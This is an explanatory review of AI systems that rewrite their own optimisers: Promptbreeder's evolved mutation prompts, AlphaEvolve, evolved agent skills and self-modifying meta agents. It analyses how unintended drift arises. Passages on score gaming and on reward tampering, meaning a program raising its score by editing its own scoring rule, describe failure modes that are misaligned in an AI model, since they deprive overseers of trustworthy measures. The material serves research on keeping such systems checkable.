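# AI systems that optimise their own optimisers: evolved mutation prompts, self-rewriting agent designers, and whether drift compounds

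## The search loop and the parts of it that can be made editable

A large language model's answer depends heavily on the text that comes before the question. The same model may fail a school maths problem when it sees only the question, and solve it when the prompt also asks for step-by-step working. People usually find good prompts by trial and error. In the early 2020s researchers began using search programs to do this, which produce many variants of a prompt, test each one on questions with known answers, keep the better ones and repeat the process. The same procedure works on agents, which are programs built around a language model that let it use tools, keep notes and work through a task in many steps.

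In most of these programs, a person writes the part that produces the variants once, and the search doesn't change it. In a few, the search can rewrite that part too, so the program changes both its prompts or agents and the way it changes them. This has some practical importance now that AI companies use AI to build AI. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported that Anthropic says its model Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development but has full autonomy in none of the work the company measured.

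### Once round the loop

For grade-school word problems, *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) started from a one-sentence description of the task: "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". That sentence, or any rewording of it, can serve as a candidate. It is a task-prompt, meaning a prompt intended to help a model answer questions in some domain.

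A mutation operator changes an existing candidate prompt to produce a new one. The evaluator then gives a language model the new prompt with a batch of problems, and the number of correct answers is the prompt's score, or fitness. Fernando and colleagues drew 100 question-and-answer pairs at random for each evaluation, so a prompt's score depends partly on which pairs were drawn.

Parent selection is the rule that determines which candidates the operator changes next. Promptbreeder draws two candidates at random and overwrites the worse one with a changed copy of the better one. Other systems store earlier candidates in an archive, so the search can return to a variant that looked mediocre at first and build on it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) draws parents from such an archive, and a candidate's odds of being chosen rise with its score and fall with the number of working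 offspring it already has.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the language model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and Σ is the scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. Promptbreeder and the hyperagents change only Σ and keep the model frozen, meaning that θ stays the same in every round.

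In older evolutionary programs, the operator was typically a short routine that altered symbols at random. This works badly on English because most random edits produce nonsense. A language model does much better, since it can take a sentence and a request to vary it and return another usable sentence. Using a language model also makes the operator easy to edit, because the operator then includes a written instruction, and whatever can rewrite a task-prompt can rewrite that instruction too.

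### The levels P, M and H

Fernando and colleagues label the texts with letters. P is the task-prompt. M is a mutation-prompt, an instruction that tells the model how to rewrite P. One of their examples begins "Say that instruction again in another way", goes on to forbid every word of the original, and ends with "there's a good chap". The program joins M and P into one string, sends it to the model, and takes the reply as the new task-prompt:

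P′ = LLM(M + P)

The plus sign means only that one text follows the other. With that M, the model might output, "Work out what this arithmetic story asks for, then write it in digits."

One level up sits H, which rewrites M. In Promptbreeder it reads "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:", and the program uses it in the same way:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

Rewriting a mutation-prompt is called hyper-mutation. The version above is first-order because it starts from the old mutation-prompt. In a zero-order version, the model writes a new mutation-prompt without using the old one, starting from the problem description and a randomly drawn "thinking style", such as "Let's think step by step".

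The evaluator scores only how the task-prompt P performs, for example on maths questions. The search can therefore judge the mutation-prompt M only through the task-prompts it produces, and it may take several generations to show whether M is good or bad. The same asymmetry holds for agents. A task agent takes the place of P and does the work that is scored, while a meta agent, or designer, takes the place of M and writes and modifies task agents. These texts are mostly code, so the designer can change far more than the wording of a sentence.

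### The regress, and self-reference as a way out

Nothing in Promptbreeder rewrites H. H instructs the model to write a summary, and summaries are short, so the search will rarely produce a mutation-prompt with a full page of careful procedure, even if such a prompt would work well. A designer could add a fourth text to rewrite H, but that text would then set the limits.

Zhang and colleagues argue in general terms that a fixed meta agent can improve the system below it only within the bounds of the meta agent's own design, and that adding a meta-meta agent just moves the problem up a level, without end. This slightly overstates the limit. A fixed improver seldom makes a change strictly impossible, since a language model asked for "a variant" could in principle return almost any text, but it does make some changes so unlikely that no practical search will find them. Promptbreeder typically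 ran for 20 to 30 generations, which is short enough that very unlikely changes are effectively ruled out.

Self-reference is meant to remove the need for a separate improver above each improver. A hyperagent is a single editable program that contains both a task agent and a meta agent. The meta agent can rewrite the whole program, including its own code, so, in the words of Ren and colleagues, "the operator can become part of its own operand".

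This is a real escape for the program, but the program is only part of the loop. Something outside still has to run it, score it and choose the next parent. Zhang and colleagues grant that a fully self-referential algorithm should be able to modify those parts too, but in their main experiments the program cannot. The same LLM also appears in both equations above, and a hyperagent calls a frozen model whenever it edits itself, so any tendency of that model affects every level at once.

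The idea is much older than language models. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its rules of thumb as objects that it could modify and test. Schmidhuber (1987), in *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, proposed applying a system's first learning strategies to themselves under evolutionary pressure, but conceded that his experiments, run on computers that were far too weak, showed no concrete case of self-reference. His *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993) derived a learning algorithm for a neural network that can run and improve its own procedure for changing its weights, and his *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1995) dropped any explicit difference between learning and meta-learning. His Gödel machine of 2003 rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential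 Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built an updated version of the 1993 network and could point to few if any practical studies in between. In evolutionary computing, Pfanschilling (2017), in *Self-Programming Mutation and Crossover in Genetic Programming for Code Generation*, moved the mutation and crossover operators into the genome, so that they evolved along with the programs they produced, and found that this needed several supporting measures. Promptbreeder brought self-reference to language-model prompts in 2023, without changing any weights, and hyperagents extended it to whole programs in 2026.

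### Drift and its sources

EURISKO also drifted, as systems with editable improvers tend to do. Drift here means a system's cumulative movement away from what its designer intended, over successive modifications. Ren and colleagues, following Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism, write that EURISKO's success depended heavily on a user who read the output and pruned "unproductive heuristic drift" by hand. Drift can have three sources, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

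Unselected drift is change in features that do not affect the score, so selection does not correct it. One task-prompt that Promptbreeder evolved for school maths has points numbered III, IV and V, but no I or II. The odd numbering probably makes no difference to the answers, so it stayed. Features with a small effect can also survive. If a prompt's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 100 random questions has a standard error of four percentage points, so a phrase that lowers accuracy by one point will usually go undetected.

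Operator bias is the average direction in which a mutation operator shifts its outputs, whether or not the score rewards that shift. Fernando and colleagues noticed in early tests that a model given a list of prompts tends to write new ones that resemble the last few. They used this tendency by sorting the list from worst to best. They also told the model that the list ran from best to worst, because otherwise its new prompts were too similar to the last one.

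Score gaming means raising the measured score, intentionally or not, without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues evolved agents that predict human judgements, such as whether a conference accepted a paper. Such agents easily overfit, which means they learn the quirks of the training cases and score well on them without judging new papers any better. For those tasks, the team chose parents by their scores on a separate validation set.

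A finished prompt rarely shows which source produced a given oddity. The prompt with the stray numerals also includes an instruction to write the answer "in full sentences and in words", although the original description asked for an Arabic numeral. Promptbreeder applies two task-prompts in sequence, so the second could still turn the answer into a numeral. The model may tend to write exam instructions in a schoolteacher's style, which would be operator bias. The phrase may also have raised the score, or it may have happened to be in a prompt that scored well for another reason. To find out, a researcher would have to delete the phrase and score the prompt again, or run the operator many times without selection and see whether the phrase keeps appearing.

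### Fixed reference points and the editable boundary

All of those checks need a fixed reference point, a part of the loop that the search cannot change and against which changes can be judged. The answer key in the maths example is one, because the correct answers stay the same in every generation. The frozen model also helps, because it lets a researcher compare an early prompt with a late one under the same conditions.

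Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test the company repeats with each new model release. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. These results are comparable only because the task and the checks stayed the same.

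A fixed part of the loop does not necessarily catch bad changes, though. H in Promptbreeder is fixed, but it provides no way to tell a good mutation-prompt from a bad one. A fixed evaluator checks only what it scores, and the answer key does not cover stray numerals.

The editable boundary separates what a system may rewrite from what it may not. Promptbreeder can rewrite its task-prompts and mutation-prompts, but not the hyper-mutation prompt H, the scoring, the selection rule or the model. Hyperagents can rewrite the whole designer, but not the model or the evaluation protocol, and in the main experiments they cannot rewrite parent selection either. Making the evaluator editable is risky because a program could then raise its score by changing the scoring rule. Ren and colleagues trace warnings about this kind of reward tampering back to Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in 2011.

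### Two questions

The first question is whether optimising the optimiser makes unintended change compound. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a mutation-prompt makes every task-prompt two words longer, with no effect on the score. After 20 rewrites the task-prompt has gained 40 words. Now suppose that each round also rewrites the mutation-prompt, so that it adds one more word than it did the round before. The additions grow from 2 words to 21, for a total of 230, so the drift speeds up instead of continuing at a steady rate. A real system may not behave this way. A rewritten mutation-prompt might just as well add fewer words or remove some, and at some length the extra words may begin to lower the score, at which point the evaluator starts to filter them out.

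Once designers make a part editable, it can no longer serve as a fixed standard for the rest. The second question is therefore which fixed reference points remain, and how much designers can detect with them.

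## Promptbreeder: evolving the instructions that rewrite prompts

Promptbreeder is the simplest place to look for compounding drift, because everything it evolves is short text that a person can read. Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind released it in September 2023. The version they presented at the ICML conference in 2024 keeps the algorithm and the headline scores, and adds baselines that make it clearer where the gains came from.

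### What a unit holds and how a run begins

Each run has a population of 50 units. A unit contains two task-prompts and a mutation-prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting them. For each question, the model first writes some working based on the question and the first task-prompt. The program then adds the second task-prompt and a fixed closing phrase, which for maths is "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model completes the sentence. The team took this two-step arrangement from Plan-and-Solve, a hand-written method that has the model plan a solution before carrying it out.

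In "few-shot" runs, a unit also holds two or three worked answers, which the program places before the task-prompt as examples. The program takes these from the model's own output and keeps only those that reached a correct answer. Runs without examples are "zero-shot".

The user writes only the problem description, D. The team wrote the rest of the starting material by hand, as a list of 56 mutation-prompts and a list of 39 thinking-styles. To make an initial task-prompt, the program draws one entry from each list and joins them to D, with the label INSTRUCTION before D and INSTRUCTION MUTANT after it. PaLM 2-L, the Google model in the main experiments, was not trained to follow instructions, so it continued whatever text it received. The labels made a reworded instruction the most likely continuation.

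The hand-written lists influence the prompts from the start. One thinking-style is a question about whether the problem involves systemic or structural issues, as a social policy question might. One of the initial prompts for school maths is an instruction to solve the problem by explaining why such issues "would not be the cause".

### The tournament

In each contest the program scores two units, keeps the winner as it is, and overwrites the loser with a changed copy of the winner. The copy isn't tested before it replaces the loser, but it is overwritten in turn if it loses its next contest.

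Twenty-five such contests make a generation. A run usually took 1,000 to 2,000 evaluations, and the team stopped it when the scores levelled off. Twenty generations took about 12 hours and used 301 million input tokens (pieces of words) and 6 million output tokens.

A mutation-prompt has no score of its own, so it spreads when the task-prompts paired with it win, even if it didn't help write them. A useless mutation-prompt can therefore survive several contests alongside a good task-prompt, until the task-prompts it writes start to lose.

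### The operators

Fernando and colleagues count nine operators in five classes, and the program picks one with equal probability for each child. But they describe ten procedures, one of which, crossover, is an extra step that sometimes follows another operator. The last column of the table gives the share of children that scored higher than their parents on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

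| Class | Operator | What the model receives | Child beat parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mutation | Zero-order prompt generation | D and the words "A list of 100 hints"; the first hint becomes the task-prompt | 12%, both direct operators pooled |
| Direct mutation | First-order prompt generation | The unit's mutation-prompt and task-prompt | as above |
| Estimation of distribution | Plain list | The population's task-prompts in random order, without near-duplicates | 10.7% |
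| Estimation of distribution | Rank and index | The same list, sorted from worst to best | 12.7% |
| Estimation of distribution | Lineage | The best prompts among the unit's ancestors, oldest first | 26% |
| Hyper-mutation | Zero-order | D and a thinking-style; the output is a new mutation-prompt | 42% |
| Hyper-mutation | First-order | The fixed prompt H and the old mutation-prompt; the output is a new mutation-prompt | 23% |
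| Lamarckian | Working-out to task-prompt | A correct worked answer and a request for the instruction behind it | 6.3% |
| Crossover and shuffling | Prompt crossover | Nothing; the program copies in a task-prompt from another unit | not reported |
| Crossover and shuffling | Context shuffling | Nothing; the program swaps worked answers | not reported |

The Lamarckian operator is named after the theory that parents pass on traits they acquire during life. Here the acquired trait is a successful piece of working. The program gives it to the model with a note that a friend produced it after reading an instruction, and has the model guess the instruction.

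The operator's wording can change, and so can its temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely words. In the maths runs, the temperature for writing new prompts started between 1.0 and 2.0, and in each copy it could move by up to 0.2 in either direction. The search could therefore also make its own rewriting more or less random, although the published ablations don't measure what this contributed.

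### One replication

The strings in this example all come from Fernando and colleagues, who do not report them as a single event, and the scores are made up. Suppose one unit's first task-prompt is D, "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral", and it scores 60. Its opponent has "Draw a diagram representing the problem" and scores 45. The first unit wins, and the program randomly selects first-order hyper-mutation.

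The winner's mutation-prompt is one of the 56 seeds. It begins "As a really good teacher, explain the instruction" and asks for an explanation fit for a child. The program puts H, "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:", in front of it and sends both to the model. The model returns a new mutation-prompt:

M′ = "Simplify this instruction as if you are teaching it to a child"

The program immediately joins M′ to the task-prompt and calls the model again. This time the output is a new task-prompt:

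P′ = "Generate the answer to a word problem and write it as a number."

The copy, now holding P′ and M′, overwrites the unit with the diagram. The winner keeps its old task-prompt and mutation-prompt. Fernando and colleagues apply M′ straight away so that the child's score partly reflects the quality of M′, but that score is based on only one sentence that M′ wrote. If P′ does well, the program will keep copying M′, even if the next prompt M′ produces is poor.

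Here the new mutation-prompt is one rewrite away from a hand-written seed. Longer chains are rare because zero-order and first-order hyper-mutation are equally likely, and the zero-order version discards the old mutation-prompt. If we ignore selection, a mutation-prompt is on average at most one first-order rewrite away from a seed or a newly generated mutation-prompt, and only about 3% have gone through five or more rewrites. The hypothetical growing mutation-prompt, which needed 20 rewrites in a row, would almost never occur in Promptbreeder.

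### Scores

With PaLM 2-L, a population of 50 and typically 20 to 30 generations, Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K. OPRO, a prompt optimiser from the same year, had reached 80.2%. PaLM 2-L is long out of date, so these scores are now useful only for comparing search methods. OPRO's best prompt was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", while Promptbreeder's was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark.

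On ETHOS, a set of online comments for hate-speech detection, the evolved prompts scored 89%, compared with 80% for the hand-written prompt "Determine whether a text contains hate speech". The winning pair of prompts is long and contains many criteria. It also includes advice that humorous or satirical speech may not count as hate speech even when the language is harmful. The search program added this fairly substantial policy on its own.

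The 2024 version changes little in these results. The few-shot score on one easy arithmetic set, AddSub, rose from 87.1% to 89.3%, and the maths prompt with the missing numerals now has a point II, so that only the I is absent. The useful additions are two baselines. One uses D for both task-prompts, with no search at all. The other tries 2,000 initial prompts and never evolves them, which costs about as many evaluations as a long run. Zero-shot accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

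| Dataset | D alone | 2,000 initial prompts | Full Promptbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 84.0 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| SingleEq | 94.7 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| AddSub | 87.8 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| SVAMP | 86.0 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| StrategyQA | 15.9 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 85.3 | 81.9 | 85.4 |
| AQuA-RAT | 59.4 | 57.9 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K | 60.1 | 65.5 | 83.9 |

Evolution added 18.4 points to the initial prompts' score on GSM8K, but between 0.3 and 4.3 points on the other seven datasets. On AddSub, the full system only tied with D.

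In the CommonsenseQA row, Fernando and colleagues list a D that begins "Solve the multiple choice math word problem", but the questions are about everyday knowledge, such as where one would find a revolving door. It looks like a copying slip from AQuA-RAT, which has the same description. The first task-prompt that the search settled on is this D, word for word. The mistake evidently did not lower the score, so there was no selection pressure to remove it.

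The team also ran Promptbreeder on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and reached 65.5% and 63.9% on GSM8K. The standard prompt to think step by step scored about 53% on both. One evolved prompt includes an instruction to take breaks as needed, which very likely comes from a seed mutation-prompt with a suggestion to take a short break. The other task-prompt in its pair contains a request for the final answer "in Arabic numeral format as 71".

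### Did rewriting the mutation-prompts help?

None of these scores isolates the effect of evolving the mutation-prompts. OPRO, which scored 80.2%, is an imperfect control. It has a single, elaborate mutation-prompt that never changes, but it also tests its candidates on a small fixed set of questions, while Promptbreeder draws new ones each time and has many other operators. Any of these differences could explain the 3.7-point gap. EvoPrompt, another 2023 system, uses fixed instructions for mutation and crossover and starts from a population of prompts that people wrote for the task. Fernando and colleagues describe it but give no score for it.

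Fernando and colleagues ran one control with a fixed instruction. APE, an earlier prompt-search system, prompts a model with "Generate a variation of the following instruction while keeping the semantic meaning". The control used this sentence and APE's method of creating initial prompts within Promptbreeder. On 24 small language tasks, such as forming plurals, the full few-shot system scored higher than the control on 21. The margins are suspicious, however. The control got 1% on finding the first letter of a word and 0% on listing a word's letters, while the full system got 100% and 99%. Scores this low suggest that the model was answering in the wrong format. The control also changed both the starting prompts and the mutation-prompt, so the difference can't be attributed to the mutation-prompt alone.

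The success rates in the operator table are more direct evidence, and Fernando and colleagues read them as support for self-reference. Zero-order hyper-mutation has the highest rate, at 42%, and direct mutation has only 12%, though some of these wins are luck because the 100-question scores are noisy. But zero-order hyper-mutation starts again from the problem description D and inherits nothing from earlier improvements to the mutation-prompt, so its success can't be the result of improvements building on each other. First-order hyper-mutation, which does build on the old mutation-prompt, has a rate of 23%, slightly below that of the lineage operator, which doesn't change the mutation-prompt.

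Even the gap between 23% and 12% probably overstates how much hyper-mutation helps. The 12% combines two direct operators, one of which ignores the mutation-prompt and asks for a list of 100 hints. In a separate list of how often particular mutation-prompts led to a better task-prompt, "A list of 100 hints" scores 3.4% and "100 hints" 4.3%. If those entries record that operator, and both direct operators were used equally often, rewriting a task-prompt with the existing mutation-prompt would have worked about 20% of the time. Rewriting the mutation-prompt first would then have added about three percentage points.

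The same list contains what Fernando and colleagues call the most successful evolved mutation-prompts from a GSM8K run. There are six:

| Mutation-prompt | Success rate | Closest hand-written text |
|---|---|---|
| "Please summarise and improve the following instruction" | 24.13% | H, apart from one letter |
| "Simplify this instruction by breaking it up into separate sentences", with a demand for simplicity | 17.8% | None |
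| "As a really good teacher, explain the instruction", as if to a child | 16.2% | A seed, apart from one word |
| "Simplify this instruction as if you are teaching it to a child" | 10.0% | Loosely, the same seed |
| "100 hints" | 4.3% | The zero-order prompt |
| "A list of 100 hints" | 3.4% | The zero-order prompt |

The winner nearly repeats H, the sentence the team wrote to rewrite mutation-prompts. H isn't among the 56 seeds, so it presumably got in when the model was asked to continue a text that began with H and wrote H out again. Only two of the six are substantially new. The search mostly returned what people had already put into it, although the one clearly new instruction came second.

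An ablation, which removes one part of a system to see how much worse it gets, suggests the same thing. Fernando and colleagues ran four, each with a population of 10 and 200 evaluations, and compared the population's mean score over the whole run with that of the full algorithm. In one, every unit began with H's sentence as its mutation-prompt instead of a random seed. This raised the mean score on GSM8K by 4.8 points, so a designer who picked that sentence at the start would have needed less search.

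In another ablation, the team replaced both hyper-mutation operators with direct mutation. The mean score fell by 16.4 points on StrategyQA, 4.4 on MultiArith and 4.1 on GSM8K. On four datasets the loss was under two points, and on SingleEq the score rose by 1.8. The median loss over the eight datasets was 1.4 points. StrategyQA's large drop is hard to interpret because all four ablations did badly there, losing 7 to 16 points against the same full run, which may have been lucky. The experiments are also very small, since 200 evaluations allow about 100 contests, in which hyper-mutation would be used about 22 times.

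Variety in the initial prompts mattered more than hyper-mutation. Starting with the plain problem description D instead of the reworded prompts lowered the mean score on every dataset, by 8.7 points on average. So hyper-mutation probably helps a little, and a good part of Promptbreeder's strength comes from the varied prompts it has before evolution begins.

### How much rests on the problem description

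The problem description D never changes during a run. Two of the nine mutation operators available for each child, zero-order prompt generation and zero-order hyper-mutation, start from D. Fernando and colleagues included zero-order prompt generation partly to counter divergence, so that the search could always produce new task-prompts close to the original description.

This only helps if the description D is right. In the 2024 version, the team ran GSM8K with "Write some text" as D. The best initial unit scored 57.5%, and the search reached 66.6% after 2,500 evaluations. With "Write a poem" as D, the score rose from 33.8% to 57.7%, still below the 60.1% that the correct D achieves with no search. The maths questions and answers were the same in every run, so the evaluator rewarded the right thing throughout, but it could not make up for two operators that kept reintroducing the wrong description.

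Only the Lamarckian operator can recover information about the task without D, because it works backwards from correct answers. The 2023 version tests this on ETHOS with the vague description "Solve the Problem". The full system reached 81.6%, compared with 64.6% without the Lamarckian operator. The same operator had the lowest success rate in the GSM8K table, where D was accurate and there was little to recover, so a low success rate on one task is evidently a poor reason to delete an operator.

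The ETHOS experiment also gives a rough estimate of the gain from hyper-mutation, the rewriting of mutation-prompts. When Fernando and colleagues removed it along with the random seeds and the reworded initial prompts, the score was 68.7%. Restoring hyper-mutation raised the score to 70.4%, and then restoring the random seeds raised it to 73.7%. Restoring the reworded initial prompts added the remaining 7.9 points. The 2024 version omits this experiment.

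Self-reference can help with a bad start in other kinds of systems. *Higher Order and Self-Referential Evolution for Population-Based Methods* (Coward et al., 2024) applied it to the numerical settings that control how a system learns. It found that letting the mutation process mutate its own last parameter made training less sensitive to the initial choice of settings. A badly chosen number may be easier to escape than a badly chosen description, which affects every text the model writes from it.

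### Evolved instructions in AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, evolves code instead of prompts. Language models propose changes to a program, and the system runs the changed program and scores it with a function that the user supplies. The user also marks which blocks of code the system may rewrite, so the limits on what it can edit are unusually explicit. The best-known result is a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 complex-valued matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 1969 method in that setting.

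Each request AlphaEvolve sends to its models contains earlier programs, their scores and instructions on how to propose a change. People can write those instructions, or a model can suggest them in a separate step. AlphaEvolve stores the suggestions in their own database and evolves them alongside the programs. In Promptbreeder, by contrast, a mutation-prompt belongs to one unit and disappears when that unit loses.

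Novikov and colleagues tested this step by switching it off in the search for faster matrix multiplication. They ran three random seeds and plotted the average result against the computing budget. They write that each component they removed, including the evolved instructions, accounts for a significant improvement. They give no figure for the improvement, so readers have to estimate it from the distance between two curves. They report no such ablation for their second test problem, on packing spheres.

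AlphaEvolve also optimises optimisers more literally. For many mathematical problems, it evolves a search procedure, which receives the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to find a better one. AlphaEvolve scores the procedure by the quality of the construction it finds. Promptbreeder has no comparable score for its mutation-prompts. Novikov and colleagues found that early search procedures tended to make large gains from crude starting points, while later ones were better at fine-tuning, so a procedure that suits one stage of a search can be wrong for the next.

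A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the system had helped solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had improved bounds for the travelling salesman problem. These results come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the evolved instructions contributed.

### Evolved skills in Meta Context Engineering

Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, do measure it. Their system prepares the background material, or context, that a language model receives along with a question. A base agent looks at the model's answers to training questions and uses them to build a set of files, which may hold rules, examples or code that picks out relevant passages. The base agent follows a "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts that a meta agent writes after reading all the earlier skills and the scores of the contexts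 they led to.

In Promptbreeder's terms, the context corresponds to P, the skill to M, and the meta agent's instructions to H. Those instructions are again written by hand, and the search does not change them. Selection is stricter than in Promptbreeder because each round produces one new context, which the system keeps only if it beats the current best on validation questions. The experiments ran for only five rounds.

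The clearest test uses FiNER, where the model has to label items in financial documents. DeepSeek V3.1, the model that answered the questions, scored as follows:

| Version | FiNER accuracy |
|---|---|
| No added context | 58% |
| ACE, an earlier method with a fixed workflow | 71% |
| Base agent with one fixed skill | 71% |
| Base agent with no skill | 73% |
| Base agent with evolving skills | 75% |

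The agent with evolved skills scored two points higher than the base agent with none. The other 15 points of the 17-point gain came from giving an agent files, code and freedom to organise them. All the FiNER accuracies are whole numbers, which would fit a test set of 100 items, and in that case the two points are two items. The fixed skill did slightly worse than no skill. The meta agent had written it without seeing any results, so feedback from scores seems to explain the evolved skills' small gain.

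Ye and colleagues also compared a fixed skill with no skill on five tasks in an "online" setting, where the system learns as it goes through the test questions once, so the skill can't evolve. The average gain over the bare model was higher with the skill (74.1%) than without it (71.3%), but the version with the skill did worse on three of the five tasks. Its lead comes from a chemistry task on which the bare model scored only 6%, so scoring 20% with the skill instead of 18% without it adds 33 percentage points of relative gain. Excluding that task, the average gain is about 34% with the skill and 39% without it.

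The full system, with evolving skills, beat every earlier method on all five tasks when it could go over the training data repeatedly. Ye and colleagues tested skill evolution's separate contribution only on FiNER, and they expect less benefit on tasks that depend mainly on reasoning, where hand-written workflows already do well.

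## Meta agents that design other agents, and the first that improved themselves

In Meta Context Engineering, the meta agent writes advice for an agent that people have already built. In the earlier *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), the meta agent writes the whole agent as a Python program. Hu, Lu and Clune chose code because a general programming language can express any agent, including its prompts, its tools and the order of its steps. Promptbreeder can only produce agents that apply two prompts in sequence.

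### Meta Agent Search

Their algorithm is called Meta Agent Search. The team supplies a framework of under 100 lines that handles basic tasks such as calling a language model, so the meta agent only has to write one function, which takes a question and returns an answer.

A run starts with an archive of hand-designed agents. One of them reasons step by step, another takes a vote among five answers, and a third has several copies of the model debate. Each iteration then goes as follows:

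1. The program puts the whole archive, with code and scores, into a fixed prompt that asks for an "interestingly new" agent.
2. The meta agent replies with its reasoning, a name for the new agent and the code.
3. It reviews its draft twice, first for novelty and mistakes and then against a list of common coding errors.
4. The program runs the agent on validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent sees the error message and gets up to five attempts at a repair.
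5. The agent goes into the archive with its score, however low.

In the notation used for Promptbreeder, with A for an agent:

A′ = LLM(M + archive)

M is the same text in every iteration, with no H to rewrite it, and the model behind the meta agent is frozen too. The designs change as the archive grows, but the meta agent's instructions can't be revised to make better use of the archive or to request simpler agents when complicated ones keep failing. Hu and colleagues list improving the meta agent itself as future work, under the name "Higher-order ADAS".

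### What the search found

GPT-4o acted as the meta agent and the much cheaper GPT-3.5 ran the agents it designed. A run had 25 or 30 iterations and cost about $300 to $500, mostly for testing candidates. Both models are long obsolete, so the scores matter only relative to each other:

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | OPRO (prompts only) | Meta Agent Search | Same search, empty archive at start |
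|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension, F1 score) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM (school maths in many languages, %) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects, %) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science, %) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains in reading and maths are large, but the other two gains are about the size of the error margins, a little over three points either way.

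The three best maths agents also worked on other maths questions. One scored 69.5% on GSM8K, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. Outside maths, all three beat the seven hand-designed agents on reading comprehension, but the one that was best at maths scored 62.4% on MMLU, lower than all seven.

The team also searched for agents that solve ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The best discovered agent solved 13.7% with GPT-3.5, against 8.0% for the best hand-designed one. Hu and colleagues picked their top three agents by score on the test questions, which somewhat inflates their scores. They then ran the three on other models, and one reached 48.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against 39.3% for the best hand-designed agent. Their table has exceptions to their claim that the discovered agents consistently did better on other models. The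 agent that was best with GPT-3.5 scored 38.7% with Sonnet, slightly below a simple hand-designed agent that criticises and revises its own answer.

In its published code, that agent drafts five solutions and collects comments on each from a simulated human and from three "experts", on efficiency, readability and simplicity. The score depends only on whether the grid is right, so two of the three experts comment on qualities that can't affect it directly. The line meant to "structure" the comments and avoid redundancy splits all the feedback into single words, removes duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order, so the next step receives a jumble of words. The meta agent missed this, although its fixed review prompt includes an instruction to check whether the code does what it is supposed to do. The evaluation didn't reveal it either, because the agent still scored higher than the others.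 Later designs can inherit this kind of flaw from the archive, since they borrow from high-scoring earlier ones.

### How much the designer learns from earlier designs

Hu and colleagues describe such borrowing as a strength. In the ARC run, a design from iteration 3 drafted several answers, refined them and combined the best. Later agents tended to reuse this pattern. The ideas behind the final feedback mechanism appeared in iterations 5, 11 and 12.

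El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested whether the archive helps. They kept the same pair of models and ran 30 iterations under three rules for which agents to show the meta agent. The cumulative rule, used in the original, shows it the whole archive. The parallel rule shows it only the seven hand-designed agents that the archive started with, and none of its own designs. The evolutionary rule shows it the seven best agents so far. The table gives the test scores of the agent that did best in training, averaged over three runs.

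| Benchmark | Best starting agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Showing the meta agent its whole history was worse than showing it none. There was an earlier sign of this in Hu and colleagues' own maths results, where the search that started with an empty archive scored 14 points higher. El and colleagues recommend the evolutionary rule, which scored higher than the parallel rule on the training questions. On the test questions it scored 0.7 points lower on average, but with three runs that gap could easily be noise.

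Drift cannot compound under the parallel rule, because every new agent is one step away from the hand-written library. Later agents don't inherit a bug like the scrambled feedback. At least with these models, a designer could give up inheritance altogether without a measurable loss in test score.

Later systems mostly try to show the designer less of the archive, or show it in a more useful form. The meta agent in *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026) sees a sample weighted towards successful designs and away from frequently sampled ones. *Meta-Harness* (2026) uses a coding agent as the designer. According to *HERO* (2026), that agent gets the earlier candidates' source code, scores and execution traces. The traces record what each candidate did step by step, so they can reveal causes of failure that a score alone can't.

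Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADIAS* that even a full archive is hard to learn from because it is organised by candidate. Evidence about one recurring failure is spread over many records, and useless edits pass into the next round with useful ones. Their system keeps a separate list of failures, recording what it has tried against each and what happened. It marks a failure as fixed only after two consecutive evaluations without it, and as regressed if it returns. Each revision may change at most three components, so that the system can trace each effect to a change.

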